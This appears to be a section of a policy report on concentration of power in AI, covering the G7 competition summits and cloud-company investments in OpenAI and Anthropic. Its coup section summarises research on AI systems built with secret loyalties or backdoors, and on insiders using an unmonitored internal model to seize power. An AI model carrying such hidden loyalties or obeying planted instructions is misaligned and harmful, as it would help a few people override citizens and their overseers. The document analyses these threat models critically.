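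The effect on research is more concrete. University groups without industrial-scale compute can study small models, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge a developer's claims about a frontier model. Some accept free cloud credits from the companies, which may steer them towards topics that suit the companies' platforms. A researcher can therefore be legally free to criticise a model but lack the practical means to examine it. Marciniak concludes only that universities need enough compute to test such claims without relying on the firms they are evaluating.

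This argument is weakest where it moves from control over an assistant to control over its users' opinions. Marciniak draws mostly on evidence from data centres, automation and workplaces, and does not measure whether assistants change anyone's beliefs or votes. Marciniak also accepts that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so people cannot normally invoke it directly against a chatbot company.

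Rival assistants help, because a user who distrusts one can ask another. But omissions are harder to compare than prices, because an answer doesn't show what it left out. Governments could require developers to publish their rules, allow independent testing or offer an appeal. A government that also dictated the answers, however, would hold the same power that critics fear in companies' hands.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

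Overthrowing a government, or staying in office illegally, has so far required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan or stay at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

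A plot is easier to keep secret when it involves fewer people. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 200 people will stay secret less than 2 percent of the time. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, it will stay secret about 90 percent of the time.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about the models that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and, with no effective oversight, start using it to gather power for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that plotters could take control of an automated army through backdoors, cyberattacks or instructions that insiders had planted.

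No one has yet staged a coup by using AI in place of soldiers and officials, and such a coup could succeed only if four things were true at once. AI would have to be able to do their work, governments would have to have given it that work, a small group would have to control the systems, and the systems would have to obey that group.

The handover of work is probably the weakest part of the argument, because governments can refuse it. They can keep people in the posts where the ability to refuse orders matters most, and they can buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. But a country that automates its army may gain an advantage over those that do not, so governments may feel they have little choice. It is also uncertain whether AI models will obey their owners. A model that does not reliably follow instructions would be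 of little use in a conspiracy, so progress in making AI obedient could make this danger worse.

Soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do with its army. Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons hints at how automation could change this check. A government with an automated army might instead be limited by its supplier's terms of service. A few executives would then make a decision that thousands of soldiers once made for themselves, and the government would have far fewer people to pressure.

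Rival companies offer some protection, because a group inside one company could not easily overpower everyone else if others had similar systems. But the leaders' six-month lead over open-weight developers could matter far more if AI took over most AI research. A laboratory that progressed ten times as fast as today would achieve in six months what now takes five years.

The state's coercive power protects against a coup by a company, because the police can arrest the company's executives and the government can cut off its electricity. That power does not protect against a president or prime minister who already commands the police. A sitting head of government therefore seems more likely than a chief executive to stage a coup, at least while companies depend on the state for electricity, permits and physical security. Competition law offers little protection against a coup by a head of government.

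### When governments no longer need their citizens' work

Citizens can lose power without anyone plotting to take it, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and companies need them. To make money, a business has to hire workers and please customers. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, a share that has stayed fairly stable for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

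States have needed people too, as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their people. They do not need to tax their citizens much and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can ignore everyone else.

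AI could have a similar effect on any country if it did most of the work. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent, and wages make up 60 percent of national income. It collects 26 percent of national income in tax, and about 69 percent of that revenue comes from wages. If the wage share fell to 20 percent and tax rates stayed the same, revenue would fall to 22 percent of national income, and only about 27 percent of it would come from wages. The government would then rely on the owners of AI for most of its revenue, which would strengthen the companies' hold over governments that Mukunda describes.

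A healthy democracy might use its laws to protect people from a changing economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Asking one institution to make up for another's failure can also overburden it. If a basic income replaced wages, people would depend on the state for their living as well as their rights, just when the state had less need of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk because it can emerge from many separate decisions without any one AI system behaving badly.

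The prediction rests on two uncertain claims. One is that AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. The other is that governments stop listening to people whose work they do not need. Pensioners are a counterexample to the second claim, since few have jobs but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, though pensioners have always lived in societies where most other adults worked.

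The elections of November 2026 also show that voting still works as a check on this industry. Two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, and many of the candidates with the most technology money behind them lost. But Kulveit and colleagues forecast a slow change over a longer period, so one election cannot refute their forecast.

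Concern about what AI could do to people's standing has spread well beyond researchers. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) addressed the whole Catholic Church on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Pope Leo XIII had complained that a few very rich men controlled labour and trade. The date places AI in the Church's long-running argument about workers and owners.

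### Whether a state or allied project would be safer

If private control of AI is dangerous, governments could take over the most advanced work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a partnership with companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow as the results justified more money, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Access to scarce chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. Belfield argues that such a partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or a single country.

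One argument is that frontier training will soon cost more than almost any company can afford. Belfield expected a large training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. The largest technology companies have since shown they can raise that much, so cost alone does not yet force governments to choose a single project.

Merging every project into one would also create the most concentrated market possible. It would remove the check that rival developers now provide and give a small number of officials the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. If the project's systems then did much of the government's work, the government would need its citizens less. Taking power from a company does not necessarily spread it more widely. When Britain nationalised the East India Company, control of the company's army and territory passed to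 the British government, and Indians remained without self-rule.

In an allied project, several governments could watch one another, unlike in a purely American one. How much that helped would depend on what the allies controlled. If all the data centres and models were in the United States, Canada or Italy could object to a decision but not stop it. Allies would have more power if each held a copy of the model weights or hosted part of the compute.

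This conflicts with another of Belfield's aims, preventing theft of the models. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. One site is easier to protect than seven, so the arrangement that best prevents theft is close to the one that is most dangerous if the people in charge of the project abuse it.

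## What the G7 competition authorities agreed in Rome in 2024, and what followed

On 4 October 2024, competition authorities and government representatives from the G7 countries and the European Commission adopted a seven-page joint position on competition in AI, the Digital Competition Communiqué. They named five threats to competition and six principles for dealing with them, and committed to act before the risks became "entrenched or irreversible".

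The authorities had been preparing since early 2024, when they set up a working group on generative AI and algorithms, according to Canada's Competition Bureau (2024). A declaration by G7 industry and digital ministers that March provided the mandate for the summit.

On 23 July, four of the nine G7 competition authorities issued their own joint statement. The four were the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission. They warned about concentrated control of key inputs, large digital firms extending their existing power into AI, and partnerships that could let those firms steer or absorb their rivals. They proposed the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice, and said that each authority would still make its own decisions.

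The Rome summit brought in the Canadian, French, German, Italian and Japanese authorities, as well as government policymakers. Thirty-five delegates met in private, according to the Italian authority's press release, *G7 Competition* (AGCM, 2024). They spent the first day on enforcement, using a technical paper from the working group. On the second day they discussed policy, starting from an OECD paper on how competition cases and regulation combine to limit the power of large platforms.

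### The five concerns

The authorities' first concern was control of the inputs that AI developers need. *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024), from Germany's Bundeskartellamt, adds that some of the few powerful suppliers already operate at several levels of the market. Such a supplier may gain more from weakening a rival than from selling to it.

Suppose a cloud company makes $20 million a year in profit by renting chips to a developer whose chatbot has a million subscribers. The cloud company has its own chatbot, which earns $50 a year per subscriber. If it cuts off the developer, and the developer can't get chips elsewhere, the cloud company profits if it wins more than 400,000 of the developer's subscribers. But if other cloud companies have spare chips, the developer can switch to one of them, and the first company loses the $20 million without gaining those subscribers. Authorities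 therefore look at a customer's alternatives as well as the supplier's market share.

Another concern was self-preferencing and tying. Self-preferencing is when a company favors its own products over rivals' on a platform it controls, for example by letting only its own assistant read the calendar on a phone. Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. If an office software package includes an AI assistant in its price, a rival has to persuade customers to pay for a second assistant. Customers may still find the package convenient, so an authority has to weigh that benefit against the harm to rivals.

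The authorities were also worried that firms would extend their power into adjacent markets. Firms can do this through self-preferencing and tying, or by using their data, profits or existing customers. They may also do it to protect their existing business. People who put their questions to a chatbot make fewer web searches, so the owner of a search engine has a strong reason to make sure they use its own chatbot.

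The fourth concern was partnerships and hiring that escape merger review. Merger laws generally apply when one company gains control of another or of its assets. A large company might get much of what it wants from a start-up without triggering a review, by buying a minority stake or by hiring the founders and licensing the technology. Several G7 authorities were already examining such deals when they met in Rome.

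The last concern is collusion by algorithm, which arises when competing sellers of any product use software that helps them keep prices high. It has little to do with who controls the AI industry. A city with a hundred independently owned hotels could have this problem if the hotels all took their prices from the same program.

The authorities presented all five as risks, and the FTC called them "potential competition concerns". The evidence was strongest for the first because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML already had very high market shares, although a high share does not prove harm.

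### Six principles and a promise to act early

The principles are broad enough that few companies would object to them. The middle column of the table below follows the Competition Bureau's summary, and the examples are illustrative.

| Principle | Aim | Example of what it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fair competition | Keep AI markets open and fair | A cloud company does not put rival developers at the back of the queue for chips |
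| Market entry and opportunity | Make it easier for new companies to enter | A start-up can rent compute without promising to use only one supplier |
| Consumer choice and interests | Give consumers clear and correct information | A phone owner can see what each assistant costs and choose one |
| Interoperability | Make sure AI systems can work with each other | A business can move its data and AI agents to another supplier |
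| Innovation | Support new ideas, technologies and business models | A small laboratory can test a new training method at scale |
| Transparency and accountability | Hold AI companies responsible for their actions | A developer tells business customers when it changes the model they rely on |

The Rome principles cover access and competition, which the Hiroshima code of conduct does not. But the G7 used the code to ask companies to change their behaviour, whereas the Rome principles commit only the authorities and policymakers who adopted them.

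The promise to act before harm becomes "entrenched or irreversible" reflects the common criticism that competition cases against digital companies end long after their rivals have gone. An authority that acts early has less evidence and will sometimes stop a deal that would have done no harm, but acting early can still be the better choice. Suppose an authority thinks a partnership has a 30 percent chance of creating a lasting monopoly that would cost customers $10 billion, and that blocking a harmless partnership would cost them $2 billion. The expected cost is $3 billion if the authority allows the partnership and $1.4 billion if it blocks it.

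A court might still overturn the decision to block. To prohibit a merger in the EU or the United Kingdom, an authority has to show that harm is more likely than not, and 30 percent is well below that. The communiqué did not change these standards of proof, so the promise matters most where an authority has discretion, such as choosing which markets to study and how soon to open an investigation.

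### Where the text moves from economics to politics

After discussing prices and rivals, the authorities and policymakers raised concerns in paragraph 8 of the communiqué about power over information and decision-making, as well as copyright, consumer protection and privacy. According to a passage that the AGCM quotes, such risks together "can significantly affect the diversity of voices" and the reliability of the information that reaches the public.

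This is close to the argument that an AI assistant's developer can shape what people read and decide. Competition law can address part of that problem, because variety and accuracy are aspects of a product's quality, and a merger that left the public with one AI news service instead of three would reduce both. But if a company won most users fairly and its assistant then gave slanted answers about an election, a competition authority would have no obvious case to bring.

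Authorities are wary of taking on such questions. Autorité de la concurrence's *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence* (2026), a speech given two weeks before the Paris summit, discusses the pressure on merger control to serve goals such as economic sovereignty and resilience. The French authority did not want to create an expectation that it and its German counterpart could settle "trade-offs which only elected politicians can decide on". In both countries, the economics minister can already approve a merger on public-interest grounds after the authority has blocked it, and is then politically accountable for the decision.

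The Rome text also goes beyond competition law in paragraphs 9 and 15, which endorse openness in AI and access to supercomputers. Both respond to the concern about inputs. A start-up that can download an open-weight model does not have to pay to train one, and a laboratory with time on a public supercomputer does not have to rent from a large cloud company. Competition authorities have no supercomputers to offer, so these remedies depend on the governments whose representatives also attended the Rome meeting, and on finance ministries, which did not have to agree to the text.

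Openness also conflicts with the Hiroshima code's advice to keep model weights secure, and the competition track has no authority to settle the matter.

### What the authorities did not agree to do

In the communiqué, the authorities promised "vigorous and timely" enforcement under their existing laws, closer monitoring of the AI market and more cooperation. It contains no joint cases, deadlines or new powers.

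Confidentiality is one reason competition authorities find it difficult to work together on a case. Investigators rely on contracts, internal emails and sales figures, and an authority generally cannot share these with a foreign counterpart unless the company agrees or a treaty allows it. National authorities in the EU have had a legal basis for such exchanges since May 2004, when the regulation behind the European Competition Network came into force. The French and German authorities cooperated closely on Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask permission to track their users, and the Autorité de la concurrence cites the case as a model. The Rome text created no similar legal basis for the Japanese, Canadian or US authorities.

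Some lawyers nevertheless expected the communiqué to lead to action. Mondaq's *US DOJ and FTC join G7 competition authorities* took it as a strong sign that the American agencies and their foreign counterparts intended to bring more cases against AI companies. Two years later, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) described enforcers in the United States, the EU and Britain as pursuing the bundling of AI with other products, the dominance of digital platforms and the use of pricing algorithms. That fits the prediction but is hard to attribute to the Rome meeting, because the authorities had announced much the same priorities in July 2024 and several had begun work on AI before that.

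The communiqué's more plausible effect is to bring the authorities' views closer together. A company will find it harder to dismiss one authority's theory of harm as eccentric when nine authorities have described the same five problems. This benefit is probably small, and nobody has measured it.

### Ottawa, October 2025: algorithmic pricing

Canada's Competition Bureau and its industry department hosted the next summit in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025. The authorities concentrated on the last of the five Rome concerns, and mainly discussed algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set or recommend prices.

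Such software can keep prices high even if the sellers never speak to each other. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, or $1,000 a day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other takes a day to notice, the first could win all the customers and make $1,600 that day. If the other station's software matches the cut within a minute, the first still sells about 10,000 litres but makes only $800. Neither station then has a reason to cut its price. The stations have made no agreement, so there would be none to prove in a traditional cartel case.

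Competition law applies more clearly when competitors feed private information into a shared program. According to Mayer Brown, two American federal appeals courts have made liability depend on whether the software pools competitors' non-public data. An exchange of sensitive information can be enough for the European Commission, which does not have to show a formal agreement.

The Competition Bureau has since settled a case with Kalibrate, a company that collected sales volumes from just over 60 percent of Canada's filling stations and sold the figures back to fuel retailers. The Bureau concluded that retailers could see sensitive information about individual rivals, and that Kalibrate had abused a dominant position in the supply of such data. Under the agreement, described in Legal 500's *Fuelling Scrutiny* (2026), Kalibrate must leave out confidential data on individual retailers and may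 report total sales of a type of fuel only where at least six stations in the area sell it.

The investigation began in 2024, so the Ottawa summit did not cause it. Other authorities also acted separately. The US Justice Department reached a large settlement over algorithmic collusion in November 2025, and the British authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into hotel chains that used the same data provider. In March 2026, a senior Commission official confirmed that the Commission was examining pricing algorithms on a large scale.

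These cases matter to anyone who buys petrol or books a hotel room, but they do not address concentration in the AI industry. Kalibrate, for example, does not control anything that an AI developer needs. Pricing was probably an easier subject for the G7 to discuss, because price-fixing is illegal in every member country, while members disagree about whether to impose special rules on large platforms.

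The results were also more modest than in Rome. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists two documents: an OECD scoping note on pricing algorithms and an updated compendium of each authority's work. Unlike a communiqué, neither document required the members to agree on what the problem is.

Work on the AI industry continued at the OECD, where the competition committee has examined data, then cloud services, and then AI's effects on competition in the markets that use it. The G7 can draw evidence and ideas from the committee's discussions, but they do not commit any authority to bringing a case.

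### Paris, December 2026: the inputs again

The French G7 presidency returned to the first concern on the Rome list, key inputs into AI. This was the subject of the G7 competition summit that the Autorité de la concurrence and the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control hosted in Paris on 4 December 2026. Government representatives took part alongside the competition authorities, according to the Autorité's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026).

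### What the change of American administration altered

The FTC and the Justice Department represented the United States in Rome, and both had signed the July statement. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC and was one of the best-known critics of large technology companies, issued the communiqué with the other representatives. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and Khan left the FTC.

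The Autorité de la concurrence's account of the Ottawa summit nine months later lists delegates from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It mentions none from the United States, though it still includes both American agencies among the G7 competition authorities. The American federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, the day the summit opened, because Congress had not passed a budget. The shutdown may explain the absence, so the absence alone is weak evidence of a boycott or of American policy.

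The new administration also kept pursuing algorithmic collusion, the subject discussed in Ottawa. The Justice Department reached a settlement over it a month after the summit.

American officials also continued to agree to some joint texts. G7 digital ministers adopted a declaration in May 2026, though CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) describes it as a limited deal that made progress on protecting children online and barely addressed AI's energy use. *Canada not expecting traditional joint communique after G7 leaders meet in France* (Le Couteur, 2026) reports that, shortly before the Evian summit, Canadian officials did not expect the leaders to issue a traditional joint communiqué.

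The clearest change is in Washington's aims for the industry. According to Scott, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to maintain American dominance in AI, without mandatory rules for companies such as Google and OpenAI. A government with that aim can still prosecute price-fixing at home, where the victims are American tenants or travellers. But it has much less reason to join a statement that treats the strength of American chip and cloud companies as a problem, especially when its allies might use the statement to justify cases against those companies.

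The disagreement partly predates the Trump administration. The United States had no equivalent of the EU's Digital Markets Act in 2024 either, and the Rome text says only that AI-specific regulation and other policies "may help" to make AI safe and trustworthy. Khan and the European authorities agreed more about the risks of concentration than about platform laws.

The other members can enforce their own laws against American companies without an American signature. Breaking up a company whose headquarters, engineers and data centres are mostly in the United States would be much harder, and they would depend on American agencies and courts to do it.

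## Investments and partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers

Large technology firms have gained influence over the leading AI developers mostly without buying them. By late 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, according to the public figures in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The Rome communiqué warned that such deals could escape merger review.

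All three investors are large cloud providers that sell the developers computing power, resell the developers' models to business customers and make rival models. A developer may therefore have to accommodate an investor's wishes even if the investor has no vote and no seat on its board.

### What the investor gets

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over their contracts and internal documents on these partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later but blacked out many names and figures, so the findings often refer to "at least one" cloud company without naming it.

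Much of the money goes back to the investor, which FTC staff call circular spending. Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend it all on the company's cloud, and providing the service costs $2.4 billion, the company gets $4 billion of shares for $2.4 billion. The saving shrinks if its data centres are full, because it has to turn away other customers to serve the developer. One cloud company's internal list of reasons for its partnership began with the developer's spending commitment.

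Contracts can also restrict how the developer sells its models. Under at least one agreement, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. It also could not use a substantially better version to attract customers to its own service.

The partnerships also gave the cloud companies information that may help them become competitors of the developers they invested in. They got access to models and training methods, and one saw its partner's revenue trends every week. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, employees worked inside the other company, an arrangement one firm called "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology.

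In return, developers got chips when they were scarce, discounts sometimes much larger than those advertised, and access to the cloud companies' customers. Other developers may have had to wait longer as a result. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. That could happen in any shortage, and FTC staff did not establish that a cloud company had withheld chips to protect its partner.

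Leaving a partner is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and was apparently still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that they offer only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips has to rewrite some of its software if it leaves.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about what to conclude. Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC's press release that the partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but advised readers to skip the staff's discussion of possible harms, or to read it with "tremendous skepticism". The objection is fair, since the staff had studied only three partnerships and had not analysed their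 effect on competition, but it does not weaken the evidence about the contracts. Ferguson, who succeeded Khan as chair three days later, also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology firms did not control AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and "material influence"

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Microsoft became OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and received an exclusive licence to most of its technology. Each company also paid the other a share of its revenue from that technology. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft no right to appoint a director, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI's management.

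On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to accept. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board. In December, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

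The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains the three levels of control recognised in British merger law. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it holds a controlling interest. The CMA can review a move to a higher level, but normally only within four months of the deal or of learning the material facts.

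Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had decided that the 2019 investment did not merit an investigation, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by 2023 it was too late to investigate it. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The evidence on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was mixed. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. Microsoft could use OpenAI's need for computing power as leverage. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the company seems to have built its own product on OpenAI's models. However,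 OpenAI also launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers, made a deal with Apple and raised money from other investors.

OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring and thought Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence, so OpenAI also had a reason to complain.

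In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. On 5 March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), giving particular weight to these changes, concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so there was no merger to review. The CMA added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

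The CMA had formally launched the merger inquiry only one day before dropping it, after 14 months of preliminary work and while the British government was focusing on growth, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*. The campaign group Foxglove criticised the decision, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. The political climate may have affected how hard the CMA looked for a way to continue, but its conclusion is a reasonable reading of the legal test.

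Under that test, an investor that already has material influence over a company could increase that influence over several years, most of the way to de facto control, without creating a new merger for the CMA to review.

In November 2023, Germany's Bundeskartellamt had also concluded that German merger control did not apply to Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI. It considered that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany at the time.

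### Microsoft and OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its resulting stake of about 27 percent at roughly $135 billion. The companies changed their contract then and again in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced the end of most of its remaining exclusive rights.

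| | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI buys only from Microsoft | OpenAI can buy elsewhere, but commits to a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Azure | Mostly through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with exceptions including AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
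| Revenue sharing | Each company pays the other | Continues until experts verify AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

Before October 2025, OpenAI could have threatened Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel to verify any such claim, and the 2026 agreement made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress.

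Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return no longer has to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. The deal also caps OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts those payments at 20 percent of revenue and the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue.

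Microsoft and OpenAI have since become less dependent on each other. OpenAI has contracts with Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Microsoft has released seven models of its own. But Microsoft still received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than it earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising. Because OpenAI is such a large customer, it also has some leverage over Microsoft.

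### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined Anthropic's partnerships with its two large investors, Google and Amazon, and decided that it could not review either as a merger. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's UK business was too small for the Amazon partnership to qualify for review.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values Amazon's and Google's combined holdings at over $300 billion. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds loans it could convert into more shares, which would raise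 its stake to 23.8 percent.

Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, but it has other ways to influence the company. It agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

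Anthropic also relies on the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach customers. Sales through the three companies produced 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over periods of up to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. These commitments total $269.4 billion, nearly six times its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

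Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners help it reach customers faster than it could alone. It also warned that they can see its prices and could favour their own models. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) includes an estimate that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales they handled in 2025.

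Having three suppliers gives Anthropic more protection than OpenAI had in 2023. If Amazon treated Anthropic badly, Anthropic could move some work to Google, although it would still have to pay Amazon the agreed minimum. But shared ownership can make the investors less eager to compete. When Google wins a customer from Anthropic, each $100 of profit that Anthropic loses reduces the value of Google's stake by about $13.70. This deterrent is small by itself, but it grows when the customer was buying Claude through Google's cloud, because Google also loses its fee.

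### Hiring the people instead of buying the company

When a large firm hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology, the start-up continues to exist but loses the people who made it a competitor.

The FTC study lists three such deals from 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, which had developed the chatbot Pi, to head its consumer AI division. In June, the chief executive of Adept went to run an AI unit at Amazon. In August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, the chief executive of Character.ai. Shazeer became one of three leaders of Google's work on Gemini.

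Merger law can apply to these deals. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and the related agreements as a merger, and cleared it. The harm to competition is hard to judge because start-ups that agree to such deals may already have been running out of money. If Inflection would have closed without the deal, Microsoft removed little competition by hiring its team, and the staff could keep working on AI with far more computing power. Hiring away the team of a financially healthy rival would reduce competition more.

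### Chip makers that finance their customers

Nvidia sells chips to AI companies that it partly owns. It invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and added $30 billion in February 2026, as part of a $110 billion funding round that Amazon joined and Microsoft did not, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars*. The $30 billion was about 4 percent of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

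One fear is that Nvidia will supply scarce chips to OpenAI before other developers. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI gives it only a weak reason to do so, because it would gain about $4 for every $100 this added to OpenAI's value. It would lose far more if other large customers responded by switching to Google's or Amazon's chips. The investment is more likely to affect rival chip makers, because it may encourage OpenAI to keep buying from Nvidia. The FTC found that at least one cloud company that designs its own chips valued its partnership partly because it would stop a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

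Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, has gone further by financing a customer's chip rental. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, that cover Anthropic's payments for chips. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic does not have to pay it in cash as it falls due. A debt compounding at that rate grows by more than half in five years. Such loans let a developer expand before it has the revenue to pay, but they also make it harder to tell how much chip demand the developers' customers could support.

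### Whether merger law failed

The OECD's competition committee discussed these ties on 4 December 2025. According to the *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), participants recognised that such ties can help companies coordinate chips, cloud services and models, raise the return on research and secure supplies. They can also restrict or delay rivals' access to computing power and give companies less reason to compete. Some participants worried about "killer acquisitions", in which a firm buys a young rival to stop it from growing.

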